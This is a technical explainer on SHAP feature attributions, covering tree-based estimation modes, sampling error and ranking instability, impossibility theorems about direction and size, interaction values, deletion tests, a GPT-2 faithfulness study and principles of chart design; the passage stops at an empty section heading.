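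The path-dependent mode needs no separate background data. When the tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Researchers disagree about what this estimates. Chen and colleagues call it a biased estimate of the conditional version. Liu and colleagues treat it as an approximation of the marginal version, and prove that when features are correlated, it can stay wrong even with unlimited data.

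The path-dependent result can also change with the order of the questions in the tree. Suppose we drop C from the example and let A and B be equal in 80 percent of cases, with each still 1 half the time. One tree asks about A first and another asks about B first, but both compute A + 2AB for every input. For the case A = B = 1, the base value is now 1.3, and these are the SHAP values:

| Calculation | A | B | Sum |
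|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, either tree | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about A first | 1.40 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| Path-dependent, tree that asks about B first | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.70 |

The two trees are the same function, but their path-dependent rows rank the features in opposite orders. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives another such pair of trees, which also score almost the same on the measures that training algorithms use to choose splits.

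An analyst can end up with this mode without choosing it. By default, SHAP uses the interventional mode if it receives background data and the path-dependent mode if it does not, so leaving out one argument changes the definition of the values. A third option, "approximate", considers only one order of the features. In the original example, it would give A and B values of 1 each for a tree that splits on A first. According to the documentation, this option puts too much weight on a tree's lower splits, here the split on B.

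### Learned approximators

Some systems have to explain each prediction within milliseconds. For these, developers can train a second model that takes a case and returns all its SHAP values in one pass. FastSHAP, one such method, trains the second model to minimize KernelSHAP's squared error over many cases, so training doesn't require correct SHAP values. The second model would be exact if it were trained perfectly, but in practice it has errors that vary from case to case and between training runs. Explaining the same case again with the same trained model does not reveal these errors.

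FastSHAP was designed for the conditional version, but the approach works with others. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained approximators with additivity built in for all eight of the value functions they compared. They measured how often each approximator's most important features matched those from KernelSHAP with many samples. The match was best for the value function that sets missing features to zero, but even there the approximator and KernelSHAP disagreed on the top feature, the first bar in the chart, in about 10 percent of explanations.

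### What the additivity check catches

The additivity check adds the SHAP values to the base value and compares the total with the model's output. All of these results for the example pass it:

| Calculation | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |
| One order, A before B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One order, B before A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP with two coalitions, A alone and B alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

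For these methods, passing the check is no evidence that the individual values are accurate. Some other samplers estimate each feature's value separately, so the values may not add up to the model's output. The gap is a useful warning, but software can remove it by spreading it equally among the features. This correction brings the estimates closer to the true values overall, as Chen and colleagues note, but it also means that the check can no longer fail.

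The check is still worth running, because it catches faults in how an analyst has connected the explainer to the model:

- Wrong output scale. The values for log-odds add up to 3, but the model's prediction function may return the probability, 0.95.
- Mismatched preprocessing. If the explainer receives B as 0 when the model received 1, the total is 1 instead of 3.
- Wrong model version. If the deployed model has been updated to A + 3AB, its output is 4, while the old model's explanation still adds up to 3.
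- Shuffled rows. SHAP's documentation warns that the values and the predictions must cover the same cases in the same order.

To find the second and third faults, the analyst has to compare the total with the output the deployed system recorded. A check that runs the explainer's own copy of the model on the explainer's inputs would pass despite these faults. The analyst also has to check more than one case, since the old and new models above both return 0 whenever A is 0. SHAP's built-in check for tree models runs only on their raw output, which for many classifiers is the log-odds.

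### Tests that detect wrong values

The most direct test is to run the software on a small model and compare its values with those computed from all 2^d coalitions. The model should have an interaction of at least three features, because a paired sampler gets a model without one, such as the running example, right after one pair of orders. A better choice is 8ABC, where the three features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its base value is 1, and its output is 8 when all three features are 1, so by symmetry each feature should get 7/3, or about 2.33. One pair of orders instead gives 2 to the middle feature in the order and 2.5 to each of the others.

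Linear models can also be used for a test with a known answer, because the formula for their marginal SHAP values (coefficient times distance from the background mean) works for any number of features. This test detects swapped columns, the wrong background data and the wrong output scale. It reveals almost nothing about sampling error, because a feature in a linear model adds the same amount in every order, so a single order already gives the exact value.

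These tests don't show how accurate the software is on the real model. If that model consists of trees, the analyst can compare a sampling method with interventional TreeSHAP on the same background rows, as Chen and colleagues did in their benchmark. For other models, the analyst can repeat the calculation with different random seeds and see how much the results vary. The R function *permshap* does something similar automatically. By default, it calculates exact values for up to eight features. For more features, it keeps sampling until the values are precise enough and then reports standard errors.

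Repeated runs should also draw new background rows, because the choice of rows can affect the values more than the choice of orders. In the example, A's SHAP value ranges from 0 to 3 across the four possible background rows. With K random rows, its standard error is about 1.3/√K, or 0.13 for 100 rows, which is five times the error from 100 random orders. The base value changes with the sample, so the additivity check passes here too.

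Rerunning the computation cannot reveal an error that is the same every time. Path-dependent TreeSHAP returns the same values on every run, and KernelSHAP's limit of ten features always applies.

Many readers care mainly about which features come first, so the ranking needs its own test. An analyst can keep doubling the number of samples until the k largest bars (the top k) belong to the same features in every run. If two features have nearly equal SHAP values, this may take a very long time, and reporting a tie is then more accurate. With 25 background rows in the example, B ranks ahead of A in about 7 percent of runs, even though A's true value is two thirds larger.

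### How unstable rankings are in practice

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured how much explanations change with the sample of background rows, for five types of model on four datasets about credit, income and diabetes. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's tutorials, and was computed with five different samples. The highest reported disagreement about the most important feature was for a neural network that predicts whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. For the same prediction by the same network, the most important feature differed between two runs 42.9 percent of the time. Choosing the rows more carefully, with a method called compress then explain, reduced this to 32 percent.

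The network had ten features and the runs covered every coalition, so the difference came from the background rows. For the same type of network on the diabetes data and on a small German credit dataset, the top feature was much more stable, ranking first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs.

Some measures can miss this instability. The experiment used the disagreement between randomly generated explanations as a benchmark. Almost no pair of runs exceeded it in the overall distance between their SHAP values, but on the payment data 10 to 65 percent of pairs exceeded it in their top three features, depending on the model and on how the software chose the rows. Small changes in the values are enough to reorder bars of similar length. For several models, explanations of confident predictions on the payment data were less stable than explanations of uncertain ones.

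Another common remedy is to replace the background data with a few typical points found by k-means clustering. This made the rankings much more consistent across runs, but they were often wrong. For a decision tree on the payment data, the top three features differed from those found with the full training data by more than the benchmark in 89 percent of the k-means explanations, but in only 6 percent of the explanations that used randomly chosen rows.

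*The Attribution Impossibility* found less sampling noise in a network with 30 features. It explained the network 20 times with different background samples and counted a pair of features as unstable if their order flipped more than 10 percent of the time. With 50 background rows, 11 percent of the pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows, 4 percent were. Retraining the network from different starting points made 87 percent of the pairs unstable. Each retrained network is a different model and may use the features differently, so the 87 percent does not measure error in the SHAP values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that retraining generally mattered more than sampling on its two smaller datasets and less on its two larger ones.

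### Drawing the uncertainty

A bar with no error mark looks equally certain whether it was computed from ten samples or ten thousand. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends running the whole calculation several times and reporting the distribution of results, including how the ranking changes. The data for an error bar are often already available. Mayer and Wüthrich derive formulas for the standard errors of both sampling methods, and in a test with four features the formulas were accurate from 256 samples upward. SHAP's permutation explainer also has a setting for error bounds.

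Readers can't judge how secure the ranking is from error bars alone, because the errors of different features are linked. In the example, any order in which A comes out 0.25 too high also has B 0.25 too low, so the gap between them is off by 0.5. The share of runs in which a feature comes first is easier to interpret. For the network that predicts late payments, the feature with the largest average bar came first in only 70.2 percent of runs, and a chart could show that number next to the bar.

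An interval can also reflect uncertainty about the training data rather than sampling error. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a SHAP value could move if the training data had included a few more cases with unknown labels. In a leaf where 10 of 30 training cases are positive, the predicted probability is 0.33. One more case would make it 10/31 or 11/31, depending on its label, so the leaf gets a range from 0.32 to 0.35. With the tree's structure held fixed, a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, so the leaf ranges give an interval for the SHAP value. The user chooses the number of extra cases, and the pessimistic version of the method places them wherever they would move the value most. The interval has a width even when TreeSHAP has calculated the original value exactly.

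Readers may not know which kind of uncertainty a chart shows. In a small user study of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that displays how features interact, the word "uncertainty" caused confusion at first, even though all the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning. One took it to mean how unsure the model was of its prediction, though all the participants came to understand the uncertainty display. A label such as "range over 20 random background samples" would prevent that misreading.

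## Whether correct SHAP values describe the model's behaviour

Suppose that a chart's SHAP values are exact and that its label gives the version, the background data and the output scale. The 0.75 next to B is then a correct average over coalitions. A reader may take it to mean any of three things about the model:

- Use: the model uses B.
- Direction: lowering B would lower the output.
- Size: lowering B from 1 to 0 would lower the output by 0.75.

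Each claim implies the one above it, so a bar can support one claim without supporting the stronger claims below it. The SHAP values in this section are marginal unless otherwise stated.

### Whether the model uses the feature

If the values are marginal and exact, a nonzero bar shows that the model uses the feature, because an unused feature always gets zero. If either condition fails, an unused feature can get a nonzero bar. C's bar was 0.33 under the conditional version and 0.5 when KernelSHAP sampled only two coalitions.

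Even when SHAP values are correct, the model may use a feature only on inputs that never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. The marginal rule fills in the third feature with values from other cases, so it almost never equals that product. The paper also cites evidence that someone can build a discriminatory model whose attributions look harmless.

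If a feature has no bar on a SHAP chart, the model may still use it, even when the chart shows exact marginal values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

A small counterexample comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Their model has two features, and all four inputs are equally likely:

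| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average output is 0.75, and the case to explain is the first row. Feature 1 contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0. Feature 2 contributes 0.5 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The chart therefore has a bar only for feature 2. But changing feature 2 to 0 would leave the output at 1, while changing feature 1 to 0 would raise it to 1.5. Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same problem, so the problem is not limited to features with only two values.

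Feature 2 affects this model's output, but not when feature 1 is 1. A nonzero bar therefore supports the claim "the model uses this feature" only in the sense that the feature matters for some input, not in the sense that it matters for the input being explained.

### Credit for irrelevant features

A group of logicians has built a broader criticism on this distinction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) calls a set of features sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

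In the running example, when A = 0 and B = C = 1, A = 0 alone guarantees that the output is 0. B is irrelevant in this case, but its SHAP value is 0.25, so the chart shows a bar for it.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common this is among the 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, treating all inputs as equally likely. In 99.67 percent of them, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value for at least one input. In 61.72 percent, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9 percent, an irrelevant feature has the largest value.

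These percentages count a function if at least one of its 16 inputs produces a failure. The worst failure is much rarer per prediction, occurring in 1,664 of about 1.05 million, or 0.16 percent. The percentages also cover all possible functions rather than a sample of trained models, which may have fewer or weaker interactions.

In one of their examples, the model outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0, and it stays 0 if only feature 1 changes, so feature 1 is irrelevant here. Yet its SHAP value is 0.17, while each of the others gets −0.12, so the irrelevant feature has the longest bar.

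The output can't be 1 when feature 1 is 1, so learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The bar for feature 1 correctly describes this tendency over many inputs, but it misleads a reader who wants to know which features determine this particular output.

One could therefore reply that relevance and SHAP values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that early advocates promised more, including a contribution of zero for any feature with no influence on the prediction. Whether SHAP values fall short of this depends on what "influence" means. The dummy axiom guarantees zero only for a feature that makes no difference to any coalition, so it does not cover B, which makes a difference to some.

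Other critics keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes several alternatives. The one Létoffé and colleagues use sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. A feature then gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. For A = 0 and B = C = 1, A gets 1 and B and C get 0. For A = B = C = 1, A and B get 0.5 each and C gets 0.

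This solves the stated problem, but the new values are never negative and do not show how much the output would change. If the output is a number, the analyst also has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of value on 11 datasets with five types of classifier, scoring the agreement between the top five features from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, about 0.7 and 0.5 on two others, and below 0.45 on the remaining eight, with a low of 0 on images of handwritten digits. This shows that the two definitions often rank features differently, but not which ranking is more useful. The researchers' conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong, given the three higher scores.

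### Which way the output would move

Suppose a model has a single feature x and outputs 2x. If x averages 5 in the background data, the average output is 10. A case with x = 3 has an output of 6, so the SHAP value of x is −4. The value is negative even though raising x to 4 would raise the output to 8.

The negative bar means that the current value of x puts the output below average. Some readers confuse this with the direction claim, which is about the slope, or how the output responds when x changes. In this example, a reader could calculate the slope by dividing −4 by x's distance from its average, 3 − 5 = −2. This gives the correct slope, 2, but it assumes that the model is linear, and the chart does not show whether it is.

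Kumar and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails. The output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a SHAP value of 2. Dividing the SHAP value by the distance of x from its mean gives a slope of 2. But the curve peaks at x = 1, so any change in x would lower the output.

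If a model has only one feature, the SHAP value at x is the output at x minus the average output, so it contains no information about the output at nearby values of x. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) write in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that, contrary to popular belief, SHAP values are unrelated to the model's gradient (its slopes at the case being explained), however many features the model has.

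### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. For example, the model 2x has an output of 6 and a slope of 2 at x = 3. Changing its outputs only for values of x far from 3 can change the average output without affecting the model's behaviour near x = 3. The SHAP value at x = 3 is then +4 if the average becomes 2, and 0 if it becomes 6. The same method works for a model that slopes downward there, so any SHAP value is compatible with any slope.

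The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete, which is another word for additive, and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case. In any model that depends on a single feature, the two properties require that feature's attribution to be the output minus the average output. The argument about 2x therefore applies to all these methods.

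The result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the background data lie outside the range the user cares about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user sees only the attributions for one case and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The theorem states that

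$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Here, sensitivity is the test's lowest rate of correct answers across all falling models, and specificity is its lowest rate across all rising models. If a test correctly identifies every falling model at least 80 percent of the time, there is at least one rising model that it correctly identifies at most 20 percent of the time. Ignoring the chart and guessing "falling" 80 percent of the time would do as well.

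This worst-case result shows that the attributions alone give no guarantee, but real training might rarely produce the models it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered the average case, using models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with suitable background data, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

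They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 cases. To find the true behavior, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values within 10 percent of its range on either side. One task was to tell from the attribution whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher average output, and another was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

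SHAP would have done poorly on the direction task even if the networks had been linear. In the test, a high enough SHAP value counted as a prediction that the output would rise. But in a linear model, the sign of the SHAP value depends on both the slope and whether the feature is above or below its average, so for a symmetrically distributed feature it matches the sign of the slope only about half the time. The experiment is good evidence against reading the sign as a slope. It does not test readings that also take the feature's value and average into account, although the theorem rules out a guarantee for those too.

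### How far the output would move

Two models can also have identical charts but respond differently to the same change. The running example, f = A + 2AB, and a second model, g = 2.5A + 1.5B − 1 (not the earlier g, which used C), both have a base value of 1. C gets a SHAP value of zero in both.

| Case | Output of f | SHAP values of A and B | Output of g | SHAP values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
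| A = 1, B = 1 | 3 | 1.25, 0.75 | 3 | 1.25, 0.75 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0.75, −0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25, −0.75 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | −1.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.25, 0.75 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | −0.75, −0.25 | −1 | −1.25, −0.75 |

For A = B = 1, the two models have identical bar, waterfall and force charts. If B changes to 0, the output falls by 2 under f and by 1.5 under g. Neither drop equals B's SHAP value of 0.75, and a reader can't tell from the charts which drop would occur.

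For any model and any case whose features all differ from their background averages, there is a linear model with the same base value, output and SHAP values for that case. Each of its coefficients is the feature's SHAP value divided by the difference between the feature's value and its background average. A chart of one case therefore cannot show whether the features interact.

In g, 0.75 is exactly how much the output falls on average, from 3 to 2.25, when a random draw from the background data replaces B. In f, the same replacement lowers the output by 1 on average, so even this weaker claim about size holds only for a model without interactions.

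Kumar and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. If any feature is unknown, the average output is zero, so only the last feature to become known changes it. Averaged over all orderings, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two features equal to 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each bar is 5. Lowering the first feature by 1 would cut the output to 0, but lowering the second by 1 would cut it only to 9.

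### What is exact for additive models

The picture is better for additive models, in which each feature contributes through a function of its own:

$$f(x)=c+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

The functions can have any shape. When feature i joins a coalition, only its own term changes, so it adds the same amount in every order:

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal SHAP values recover such models exactly, however strongly the features depend on one another.

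The average in the formula is the same for every case, so it cancels when we compare two cases. For the model 2x, the SHAP value is −4 at x = 3 and −2 at x = 4, and the difference of 2 equals the change in output. A scatter chart of an additive model therefore shows each feature's curve, and we can read both direction and size from it wherever there are enough dots. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which is about the attributions for a single case.

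The method fails when features interact. When A = 0 in f, changing B from 1 to 0 lowers B's SHAP value from 0.25 to −0.25, but the output stays at 0. A's SHAP value rises by 0.5, which offsets the drop, even though A has not changed.

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) reply to the impossibility results by showing when SHAP succeeds. They prove that conditional SHAP can answer any question about a class of models if and only if the class contains no interactions, which they define to include those that arise from correlated features. The result must refer to SHAP values as functions over many cases, because a single value does not reveal the slope even in a one-feature model.

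They also suggest training an additive model on the same data as a practical check. If it is as accurate as the original model or reproduces the original's predictions, the SHAP values are generally trustworthy. When the task was recognizing birds in photographs, they found a large gap between the additive model and the original.

Checking whether an additive model reproduces the original model's predictions is a stronger test than checking whether it is equally accurate. Two equally accurate models can make different errors, and if they do, the additive model's simplicity is little evidence that the original is simple. Even a close match in predictions shows only that the models agree on inputs like those in the data, while marginal SHAP values also depend on the original model's predictions for unusual combinations of feature values.

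### Interaction values

Another response is to show the interactions. One starts from the payoffs and gives each set of features the part of its payoff that its smaller subsets do not explain:

$$m(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

For A = B = C = 1 in f, A alone raises the output from 1 to 2, so m(A) = 1. B alone raises it to 1.5, so m(B) = 0.5. Together they raise it to 3, which is 0.5 more than the 2.5 their separate effects would give, so m(A and B) = 0.5. m is 0 for every set that contains C.

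A feature's SHAP value is the sum of m over all sets that contain it, with each m divided by the number of features in the set. A gets 1 plus half of the pair's 0.5, which is 1.25, and B gets 0.5 plus half of the pair's 0.5, which is 0.75. For the twin model g, m is 1.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for the pair. The interaction value therefore distinguishes the two models even though their SHAP values are the same.

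In this example, the parts also give the size of the change in output when B changes. B is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every part that involves B changes sign when B switches value, and the output changes by twice their total. Those parts total 1 in f, so setting B to 0 lowers the output by 2. They total 0.75 in g, so the output drops by 1.5. This shortcut fails with other distributions, and the analyst has to compute the parts again for the changed case.

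If a model's output is split into one part for each group of features, the number of parts doubles with every added feature. Bordt and von Luxburg propose n-Shapley values, which stop at groups of n features and divide larger interactions among the smaller groups. With n = 1, these are ordinary SHAP values. If no interaction in the model involves more than n features, n-Shapley values describe the model exactly. In a random forest that predicts income from census data, Bordt and von Luxburg found interactions among many features at once, so stopping at pairs would have hidden much of the model's behaviour.

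*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) computes and plots interaction values of any order. But 20 features have 190 pairs, more than most people could compare in a chart. *FINCH* instead lets the user add one feature at a time. For a model of bike rentals, it first plots predicted rentals by hour, with peaks at rush hour. It then narrows the data to weekends, when the peaks disappear, and then to weekends in winter. Each curve uses only real cases, so it shows how the model's predictions vary across the data rather than the effect of changing one input.

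Under the conditional version, two features can also get a nonzero interaction value when the model has no interaction between them. In the running example, the pair B and C gets −0.5 because both features carry the same information. Enouen and Liu point out that SHAP values cannot distinguish this overlap in information from a real joint effect.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers often test attributions by removing features from the input. A deletion test removes them in order of importance and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts with everything removed and puts the features back in the same order. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues score deletion for a classifier as

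$$1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x^{(0)})}$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input without its k most important features. H is the entropy of the prediction, which is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when it gives both classes equal probability. A good ranking makes the entropy rise early, which gives a score near 0.

In the running example, suppose removing a feature means setting it to 0. For A = B = C = 1, the model outputs log-odds of 3, a probability of 0.95. Removing A brings the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 0.5, so the entropy reaches its maximum at once and the ranking A, B, C scores 0. The ranking B, A, C scores 0.07, and C, B, A scores 0.41. Putting the unused feature first makes the score much worse, but the two rankings that put it last score almost the same.

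The score depends only on the order of the features, so bars of 1.9 and 0.1 would get the same score as bars of 1.25 and 0.75. The test therefore cannot support a claim about the size of the bars. It doesn't check their direction either, because entropy measures how confident the model is, not which class it favors.

A bigger weakness is that removing a feature, like the marginal rule, creates unnatural inputs, such as B = 0 with C = 1. If confidence then drops sharply, the feature may have mattered, or the drop may only be due to the unnatural input. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier criticism of importance measures that shuffle a feature's values, which have the same problem.

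The analyst also has to decide what counts as removing a feature, which is the same choice as picking a value function. A test that sets features to 0 tends to favor attributions that use 0 as the baseline. In the benchmark by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the zero baseline had the best deletion score, at 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a baseline of average values. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.13, so the gap is uncertain. The value functions that did well on deletion also tended to differ from those that did well on insertion, so which SHAP values look faithful depends on the test.

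### A test on a language model's internal features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP values with the effects of direct interventions. They studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, as it processed sentences from movie reviews. The features were components of the model's internal activity rather than its inputs. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, broke that activity into 32,768 components, each meant to stand for a recognizable concept.

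SHAP explains the output of a function, so Xie and Al-Moubayed trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a review was positive. A linear probe was 76 percent accurate, and a small neural network was 74 percent accurate. They computed SHAP values for the probes and averaged them over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased the activity of one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

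Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP value and the size of the effect was 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the neural network, both statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For direction, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was significant. SHAP agreed much better with two gradient-based methods, at 0.42 and 0.62 for the neural-network probe, so agreement between attribution methods was not evidence that they had found the features that matter.

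The direction result for the linear probe was almost inevitable. In a linear model, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average in the explained sentences and its average in the background. Both sets of sentences came from the same collection of reviews, so that difference is mostly due to chance and can have either sign. The weight alone, which is the probe's slope, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect, so the earlier distinction between sign and slope also applies to a real model.

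SHAP values for single sentences did somewhat better on direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off one active feature at a time, the average correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. They also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed, and measured how often the single-sentence SHAP values ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one. This happened 79 percent of the time when they added a clause with a sentiment word, and 52 percent of the time when they deleted such a word. Guessing would give 50 percent.

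The study's main limitation is that SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 does not use to choose the next word, and a nonzero SHAP value for that feature would still be correct. The low correlations therefore reflect both attribution errors and differences between the probes and GPT-2. The study also covered only one small model, one layer and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random selections of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction.

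### Changing the input and running the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly to answer questions about direction and size. For example, one can change B from 1 to 0 and run the model again. A single run distinguishes f from its twin, because one outputs 1 and the other outputs 1.5.

A continuous feature takes more runs, because the output might change only within a narrow range of values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough if the output can never change faster than a known rate. Suppose that this rate is 1, that the feature may move by 0.05, and that the user wants to detect any change in output of at least 0.01. Their formula gives n runs at random values a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ of detecting such a change, which is 92 percent for five runs. Searching all combinations of ten features this way takes about 20,000 runs, so the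 method works best for specific questions.

The changed input has to be one that could occur. If B and C are two copies of the same measurement, changing only B tests the program but doesn't show what would happen to a real person, for whom both would change. An analyst should run the test both ways, changing B alone and then B and C together, and report which inputs changed each time.

These runs supplement the SHAP value, which explains why the output differs from the average. A chart can show both, for example by adding a note next to B's bar of 0.75 that reads, "If B were 0 and nothing else changed, the output would be 1 instead of 3."

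## When a chart matches the attributions behind it

Software draws SHAP values using an encoding, a rule that turns the numbers into positions, lengths, colors and an order. An encoding matches the attributions if readers can recover them from the chart and would not infer anything from it that the attributions don't contain. This is a narrow standard, because a chart can match SHAP values that are badly estimated or were computed to answer the wrong question.

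### All the facts and only the facts

The standard comes from research on APT, a program that designed charts automatically and needed a precise rule for rejecting unsuitable ones. In *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (Mackinlay, 1986), a type of chart can express a set of facts only if it encodes all of them and nothing else. Mackinlay illustrates the second condition with a bar chart of cars and the countries they come from. A reader can look up every car's country, but the bars differ in length, which suggests that American cars are longer or better than the others.

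SHAP's beeswarm chart can have the same fault, because its blue-to-red color scale suits age but not a category stored as a number. SHAP's documentation page *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* uses these colors for a diabetes dataset in which sex has two values. According to the page, "blue will mean male (or female?)", which suggests that even the writer could not tell which sex blue stood for.

A chart can contain all the right facts and still be hard to read, so Mackinlay also ranks encodings by how accurately people judge them, building on experiments by William Cleveland and Robert McGill. People compare positions on a shared axis more accurately than lengths, and color ranks last for showing quantities. The most important information should therefore get the most accurate encoding.

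In SHAP's bar chart, every bar starts at zero, so the reader can compare the positions of the bars' ends on a shared axis. In a waterfall or force chart, each step starts where the previous one ended, so the reader has to compare lengths. The beeswarm chart shows the SHAP value by position and the feature's own value only by color. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much age contributed, but a scatter chart is better for seeing how the contribution changes with age, because it shows both values by position.

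### Three principles

Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*, judge a chart by what happens to the picture when the data change.

Suppose we reverse the sign of every SHAP value in the example, so that 1.25, 0.75 and 0 become −1.25, −0.75 and 0. There are two routes to a bar chart of the new values. We can change the numbers and then draw them, or we can draw the original numbers and then flip every bar to the other side of zero (and swap the colors, if they mark the sign). Both routes lead to the same chart. Mathematicians say that a diagram of such routes commutes, and they write it as an equation:

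$$v\circ r_2\circ\alpha=\omega\circ v\circ r_1$$

Each side reads from right to left. On the left, α changes the data, r₂ stores the result in a computer, and v draws it. On the right, r₁ stores the original data, v draws them, and ω changes the drawing. Storage is a separate step in the equation because it adds details that the data don't have. For example, a table has to put features in some column order, even though the set of features has none.

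The principle of representation invariance says that a chart should stay the same when only the way the data is stored changes. If it doesn't, the chart has a hallucinator. Suppose a dataset stores women as 0 and men as 1, and an analyst swaps the codes and adjusts the model to match. Every prediction and every SHAP value stays the same, but in the beeswarm chart the blue dots for sex turn red and the red ones turn blue.

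Conversely, the principle of unambiguous data depiction is that if two pictures are the same, the data behind them should be the same too. A change in the data that leaves the picture unchanged is called a confuser. SHAP's bar chart for many cases has a confuser because it shows mean absolute values. If we replace the example model f with −f, every SHAP value changes sign and A lowers the output where it used to raise it, but the bars stay the same.

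The principle of visual-data correspondence applies when both the data and the picture change. An important change in the data should be recognizable as such in the picture, and a conspicuous change in the picture should reflect an important change in the data.

A chart has a jumbler when the picture changes but the viewer cannot work out what happened to the data. For example, when a waterfall chart's combined row for the smallest contributions grows, readers cannot tell which feature is responsible.

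A misleader is a conspicuous pattern in a chart that represents nothing important. SHAP's layered violin chart can produce one. It replaces the beeswarm's dots with smooth colored shapes stacked on top of one another, always with low feature values in the middle and high ones at the edge. According to SHAP's documentation, the order of the colors has no inherent meaning, but a blue core with a red rim can look like a finding.

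Whether a SHAP chart has failed depends on what we treat as the data. Kindlmann and Scheidegger treat two random samples from one population as two representations of the same underlying data. By that standard, if two draws of background rows put different features at the top of the chart, the reordering is a hallucinator, meaning a change in the chart without a change in the data. Someone who treated the computed SHAP values as the data would blame the sampling, not the chart.

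The models f and g raise the same issue, since their charts for A = B = 1 were identical. If the data are the models, this is a confuser, and redesigning the chart cannot remove it as long as the chart shows the same numbers. The charts are fine if the data are the SHAP values, because those were identical too. For judging an encoding, the useful choice is to treat the SHAP values, the base value and the feature values as the data.

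### Omission and distortion

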